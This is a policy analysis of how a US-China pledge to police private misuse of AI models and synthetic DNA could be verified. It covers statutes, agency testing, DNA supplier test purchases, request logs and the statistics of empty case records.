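The pledge would give the United States a way to complain about attacks that use Chinese models without asking China to stop publishing them. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and his response was to keep American laboratories ahead. A technological lead does not help a hospital if its attacker has downloaded a model that is good enough for the attack. If the attacker were in China, the pledge would entitle American officials to a reply, an investigation and an account of the charges.

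In return, the United States would have to pass laws it does not yet have on screening DNA orders and on preparation by a person acting alone. American cloud companies and model hosts would have new duties. The US government would also have to answer Chinese reports about people in the United States, and accept in a political text a standard of care that it does not recognize as general law in cyberspace. Trump's opposition to regulating AI would be less of an obstacle to the criminal offences than to the duties for companies. He has called the Justice Department his guardrail, in effect saying that he prefers prosecuting offenders to controlling developers.

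Beijing would benefit mainly from American acceptance that publishing a general-purpose model is lawful. Almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat any pressure on them as an attempt to hold back its industry. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators already suspect Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. China would also get warnings about threats to its networks, which could be valuable because its institutions have no access to Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with Mythos.

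China would give up some freedom to decide which hackers to pursue. It does not extradite its own citizens and has no extradition treaty with the United States, so its courts would have to try people for crimes against Americans. A 2000 agreement on legal assistance already lets the two governments exchange evidence for such trials. China would also have to refuse evidence requests from friendly governments pursuing their critics, and accept a narrower definition of misuse than its own laws use. The narrower definition may be the hardest concession, because China has preferred broad terms in nearly every text it has proposed.

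## How promises to police private misuse could be checked

A government could sign a pledge like the sample and ignore it for years before anyone noticed. Inspectors cannot count the copies of a published model, so other governments would have to check whether the signatory has a law against misuse, whether its agencies can enforce that law, whether they do, and whether misuse falls. Success on one of these checks is weak evidence of success on the next. Russia, for example, had hacking laws and could find the REvil gang, but its courts did not convict the suspects of attacking American companies.

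| What to check | Evidence | Who could collect it | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law exists | Statutes, start dates, court rulings | Any lawyer who reads the language | Pass a vague law, or never bring it into force |
| Agencies can enforce it | Site visits, exercises, test purchases | Experts from other states, hired testers | Show visitors the best unit, or warn suppliers of a test |
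| They do enforce it | Response times, charges, verdicts | The government that asked for help, court observers | Answer the easy requests and convict minor offenders |
| Misuse falls | Incident reports, victims' losses, refused DNA orders | Victims, security companies, other governments | Stop looking, or record attacks as accidents |

### Reading the law

Statutes are the easiest evidence to get, because outsiders can usually collect them without the government's help. The 1540 Committee already does this for weapons laws in its matrices. But a law on the books can have no effect. Britain's offence for AI image generators still had no listed start date four months after the act became law, and a government acting in bad faith could delay an offence's start indefinitely. It could also secretly order police to leave a certain group alone, which nobody would discover by reading the statute.

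Reviewers could give every government the same ten invented cases and ask its prosecutors to state in writing which offence covers each case and how early they could make an arrest. One case might involve a man who retrains an open model on virology papers. An honest American answer would be that the charge is open to dispute until he orders DNA. A government could answer falsely, but other governments could cite its answer if its prosecutors later declined a similar case.

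### Testing whether agencies can act

Experts from other states can visit and interview police and prosecutors, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force's mutual evaluations. A host state can prepare by presenting its best officers, but reviewers can make this harder by choosing the city and case files themselves on the day of the visit. They can also send a practice alert to the national contact point at night and time the reply.

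DNA suppliers can be tested more directly, by ordering sequences they should refuse and counting how many arrive. Such a test can take little effort. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a 2026 guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office and that nobody asked any questions.

The design of a test affects what it proves. Nearly every supplier in the MIT test sent disguised influenza fragments, and twelve of the companies belonged to the industry's screening consortium. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* recounts the consortium's reply that the test was misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. This is a fair objection to using the result to measure how suppliers treat strangers, but a weaker defence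 of how they check sequences, since a dangerous buyer may also work at a good university.

A better test would vary both the buyer and the order. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research group, planned such tests for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* proposes varying the type of customer and the risk level of the sequences ordered, and consulting suppliers and police on the design.

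Test purchases give results quickly because the testers know how many suspicious orders they placed. If a country's suppliers missed one dangerous order in five, their chance of catching all of 20 independent test orders would be about 1% (0.8^20). Catching all 20 would therefore be good evidence that they miss fewer than one in five. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, with 33% in China and 25% in the United States. That is about 66 and 50 companies, few enough to test every one each year.

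A state could cheat by warning its suppliers when a test was due. Suppliers could also screen foreign orders strictly and domestic ones carelessly. Testers would therefore need local buyers and secret dates. But a government that secretly sent testers into another country could break that country's law, and Corfu Channel suggests that the need for evidence would not excuse this. States should consent to testing in the pledge itself, for example by letting each side place 30 test orders a year through buyers who hold a sealed licence.

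Publishing the detailed results would help criminals. IFP opposes public lists of the suppliers that screen, because a malicious buyer could then choose one that does not screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Fewer than 2% of cars in the cities that adopted LoJack carried it, but thefts fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars were protected. Reviewers could publish a national score and name the failing suppliers only to the government that regulates them.

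The national score also needs a meaningful pass mark. IFP's model of an attacker's choices suggests that screening achieves very little until more than half of suppliers do it, and IFP wants 80% to do it by 2030. On that model, a government that raised coverage from 10% to 20% could report that coverage had doubled, with almost no gain in safety. The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how attackers behave, and IFP itself campaigns for compulsory screening. Cost is a poor excuse for missing the pass mark, since IFP cites a study in which checking a customer's identity cost $1.18 with AI assistance, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer.

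Shared software could make the results easier to compare. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a design that uses short, fixed-length stretches of DNA. It starts with the stretches found in controlled organisms and adds variants that would probably still work. It then removes any stretch that also occurs in harmless organisms, and the rest form the screening set. Two governments that adopted the same set would at least agree on what counts as a dangerous order. They would still need test orders, because a supplier might not run every order through the software.

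Testers could check other companies in similar ways. They could try to rent a large amount of computing power with false identity papers, or report a harmless dummy file to a model host as an illegal model and see how long the host takes to investigate.

### Requests for help, 2015 to 2017

A government that asks another for help can itself collect the best evidence of enforcement, because it knows what it requested and when the other replied. The United States and China have tried this kind of mutual review. In September 2015 they agreed that senior officials would meet twice a year to review the "timeliness and quality of responses" to requests about malicious cyber activity. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), each side would also update the other on its investigations, and a hotline would handle problems with requests.

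At the first meeting, that December, ministers agreed on guidelines for making and answering requests and assessed progress on cases they had identified in September, according to the joint summary in "The World and Japan" Database (2015). By the third meeting, a year later, officials were using a joint status report on cybercrime cases to evaluate their cooperation. They also planned to pick priority cases and tell each other how useful the shared information had been, according to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). That summary gave no figures, so outsiders could not tell whether answers to requests were getting faster or better.

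There was some early success soon after the 2015 summit, when China arrested several hackers whom American officials had identified. Brookings' *A new type of cyber relations* advised Washington to watch whether China prosecuted them, whether it responded to other complaints, and whether attacks fell.

The arrangement survived a change of president but failed in a difficult case. In October 2017 the two governments again promised timely responses, according to the Department of Justice's *First US China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*. That month the United States used the dialogue to ask for help stopping Boyusec, a security company in Guangdong. American prosecutors believed three of its employees had broken into the email of an economist at Moody's Analytics and stolen data from Siemens and the navigation company Trimble. The United States received "no meaningful response",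 a spokesman said in The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Hacking* (2017), so it published the charges in November.

Boyusec had disbanded ten days earlier. The Chinese authorities may have closed it quietly, or its owners may have been warned and closed it themselves. Neither would replace an investigation, since the same people could open another company. The United States was still dissatisfied the following year, when the Department of Justice listed better Chinese responses to requests for legal assistance among the goals of its China Initiative.

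A simple average of response times would have hidden this failure. Suppose a government receives 50 requests in a year. It answers 45 within a week, all about ordinary fraud, and ignores five about a single hacking group. Its response rate is 90%, even though it has protected the group that mattered most. The two sides should therefore grade each request by seriousness when they send it, and report the most serious ones separately. They should also record when each request arrived, when the other side acknowledged it, when an investigator first acted on it, and when the case ended, because an automatic reply would speed up only the acknowledgement.

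The government making the requests could also cheat, by sending hundreds of vague requests to ruin the other side's record. To prevent this, the review should count only requests that meet an agreed standard of detail. Ukraine's notes to Russia about terrorist financing, which were detailed enough to require an investigation, are a reasonable model.

### What an empty record proves

The final check is whether misuse falls. One way to tell is to count cases, and an example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose that people in two states, one diligent and one lax, each make two serious attempts at misuse a year on average. The diligent state detects half of the attempts made there, and the lax state detects a tenth. On average, the diligent state would then find one case a year (2 × 0.5), and the lax state one every five years (2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year).

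The actual number of detected cases varies by chance around these averages. If attempts occur independently and at a steady average rate, this number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding no cases is e^(−m), where m is the average number expected and e is about 2.718. That chance is e^(−1), or 0.37, for the diligent state and e^(−0.2), or 0.82, for the lax one, so a year without cases is quite likely in either state.

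Over five years, the expected number of cases is five for the diligent state and one for the lax state. The probability of recording no cases is then e^(−5), or 0.007, for the diligent state and e^(−1), or 0.37, for the lax one, so five years with no cases would be very surprising if the state were diligent.

Now suppose attempts are much rarer, at one a decade. Over five years, the expected number of cases is 0.25 for the diligent state and 0.05 for the lax one.

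| Attempts a year | Period | Chance of no cases, diligent state | Chance of no cases, lax state | Chance that the state is lax, after no cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 0.37 | 0.82 | 69% |
| 2 | 5 years | 0.007 | 0.37 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 0.78 | 0.95 | 55% |

The last column shows the probability that the state is lax, as judged by an observer who initially thinks it equally likely to be diligent or lax. This is the lax state's chance of an empty record divided by the sum of the lax and diligent states' chances. With frequent attempts, five years without cases raise the probability from 50% to 98%. With rare attempts, five such years raise it only to 55%, and reaching 98% would take a century without cases.

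The difference between the two states still matters a great deal when attempts are rare. Over the same five years, the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected is 22% in the diligent state and 36% in the lax one. If the attempt were a plan to release an engineered virus, other countries would want to know whether a state was diligent or lax, and they could not learn this from the case count. For synthetic DNA, the count so far is zero everywhere, as IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used it to build a biological weapon.

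The calculation also assumes that the observer knows how many attempts people make. In reality, the observer would not know this. A diligent state with 0.4 attempts a year and a lax state with two would both average 0.2 cases a year, so their records would look the same. Good policing may also discourage attempts, so the best police may have the fewest cases. A new pledge could increase the number of cases simply because the police had started looking.

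Counts are much more useful for common crimes. If criminals in a country launched 200 ransomware attacks a year, a diligent state would detect about 100 and a lax one about 20, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Reports from foreign victims can also help estimate the share of attacks that police detect. If victims trace 40 attacks to the country and its police had already found 20 of them, the police are probably detecting about half. This estimate is unreliable if the police learned of those attacks from the victims.

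A fall in attacks may not show that a government is policing private hackers. Experts generally agree that Chinese commercial hacking declined substantially after the 2015 agreement, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*. But in that part of the agreement, each government promised not to steal commercial secrets or support such theft. A government can order its own hackers to stop, so the decline is weak evidence that it would police independent criminals.

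For rare catastrophes, reviewers have to rely on more common related events. They could count the suspicious DNA orders that suppliers refuse and report, and check how many of those reports police follow up. Test purchases are better because the testers know how many attempts there were.

### Tolerated groups and selective trials

A government that shelters one group may cooperate well against all the others, so reviewers should compare how it treats similar crimes. If its police arrest ransomware gangs within weeks when the victims are local, but never when all the victims are abroad, lack of skill does not convincingly explain the difference.

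It is much harder to show why a state tolerated the hacking. Security companies linked Boyusec to a known hacking group, and one of them, Recorded Future, reported indirect ties to China's Ministry of State Security. The ministry may have directed the hacking, or officials may have ignored it, and the unanswered request is consistent with both explanations. If a state has pledged to investigate, the victim can complain without deciding which explanation is right, because failing to respond breaks the pledge in either case.

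A government that prosecutes selectively looks better in statistics than one that refuses to prosecute. It can charge a protected hacker with a minor offence, or use the new criminal laws against people it already wanted to imprison. Each side should have to report the charge, verdict and sentence in every case the other side raised, which would have exposed the problem with the REvil trials. Closed trials would make this harder, so a state that holds them should at least have to supply a written summary of the judgment.

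### Private hardware and secret evidence

Reviewers cannot fairly blame a state for failing to detect someone who quietly runs a model at home. Most proposed methods for verifying AI agreements would also miss that person. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. These relied on security features in AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and measures involving staff, such as whistleblower programmes. Someone working alone on a gaming computer has no such device attached and no staff who could report the misuse. Reviewers can only judge what the state did after the person left some trace outside the home.

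Whistleblowers could help more with groups that the state tolerates, because some official has to tell the police to leave the group alone. But whistleblowing is very risky in a country that punishes leaks severely, so a lack of whistleblowers would prove very little.

An accusing state may have secret intelligence that it cannot safely share. The United States, for example, may know where a gang is from an intercepted telephone call. If it reveals the call, it may lose the source, and an official who protects the gang may warn the gang. American officials can leave out the source and pass on details that ordinary police could confirm, such as a server's address or a payment account. They could also hand over a digital fingerprint of the full file, a short code calculated from its contents, and release the file years later. The recipient could then use the code to check that nobody had altered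 the file since, but not that the accusation was true.

Sometimes nothing useful remains once details that would reveal the source are removed. The other government then has no specific information to act on, and the review should not count its inaction as a breach. Some true accusations will fail as a result, but otherwise a rival could establish a breach just by claiming to have evidence that nobody else may see.

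### Who should do the checking

Self-reporting is the easiest arrangement for governments to accept, but it is also the easiest to abuse. It works adequately for statutes, because outsiders can compare the report with the published text, but badly for enforcement, because the government chooses which cases to describe.

In a bilateral review, each side has a reason to find the other's failures and already holds half of the correspondence. But the reviewers are also rivals, so either side can exaggerate a failure to gain an advantage in a trade dispute, or ignore one to protect a summit. They can also stop meeting when relations are bad, which is when complaints are most likely.

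An independent body could compare many countries by the same standard and would have less reason to favour either power. But it would depend on others to appoint its staff, fund it and give it access, and governments can use that dependence to keep it weak, as they have with the 1540 Committee's experts.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Both governments would probably accept self-reporting, since they already report on their own compliance with Resolution 1540. Both have also undergone mutual evaluation as members of the Financial Action Task Force, so neither objects in principle to foreign experts examining its laws and police. They would find it harder to accept such an examination on AI, where each suspects the other of trying to win a race.

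The United States would object most to a new international body, given President Trump's promise to reject any global mechanism for controlling AI. China might object most to inspection by Americans. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials have publicly defended the AI talks as a source of insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can read those public statements, and could reasonably suspect that an American reviewer was also collecting intelligence.

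A bilateral review with equal duties has the best chance of being accepted. At the Shenzhen summit in November, President Xi said that cooperation on drugs and online fraud had brought results and could go further on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This suggests that Beijing could accept a review in which American and Chinese police had to answer each other's requests by the same deadlines. It would be much less likely to accept one that assessed only China.

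In the drug talks, too, the two governments tend to offer new rules and arrests as proof. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after the September summit, the United States welcomed Chinese export controls on two more fentanyl ingredients, and both sides pointed to recent arrests. Such measures are real evidence, but governments can produce them quickly before a summit.

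The new channel for AI incidents could carry requests about private misuse, but China and the United States describe the talks behind it differently. China calls them an AI dialogue, while the White House uses the term "Super Intelligence" and says the leaders chose it for the technologies the arrangement covers, according to EconoTimes. A narrow reading of that term might exclude a crime committed with an ordinary open-weight model a year behind the most capable ones. The governments have also not said publicly which incidents each side must report.

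Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help the US and China establish the facts early in a crisis, and that they could set these up without first trusting each other (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Earlier hotlines have a patchy record, however. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Lim and Kok also point out that the plan has no role for companies. This is a serious gap for policing private misuse, because cloud firms, model hosts and DNA suppliers hold much of the evidence.

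Other disputes could easily interrupt a review. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of copying American models through "malicious campaigns", which Beijing denied. The two governments are still arguing over AI chips, and their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The review should therefore run on fixed dates and not depend on a meeting. Each side would send its log of requests and outcomes every six months, and a missing log would be recorded as a failure.

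An independent body might be acceptable for DNA suppliers alone. The industry's screening consortium already includes Chinese and American companies, and test orders would expose no state secrets. The two governments could each choose half of a small technical team, which would place the orders and report a score for each country. Beijing would have to trust American buyers with a few licences in China, and Washington would first have to make screening compulsory.
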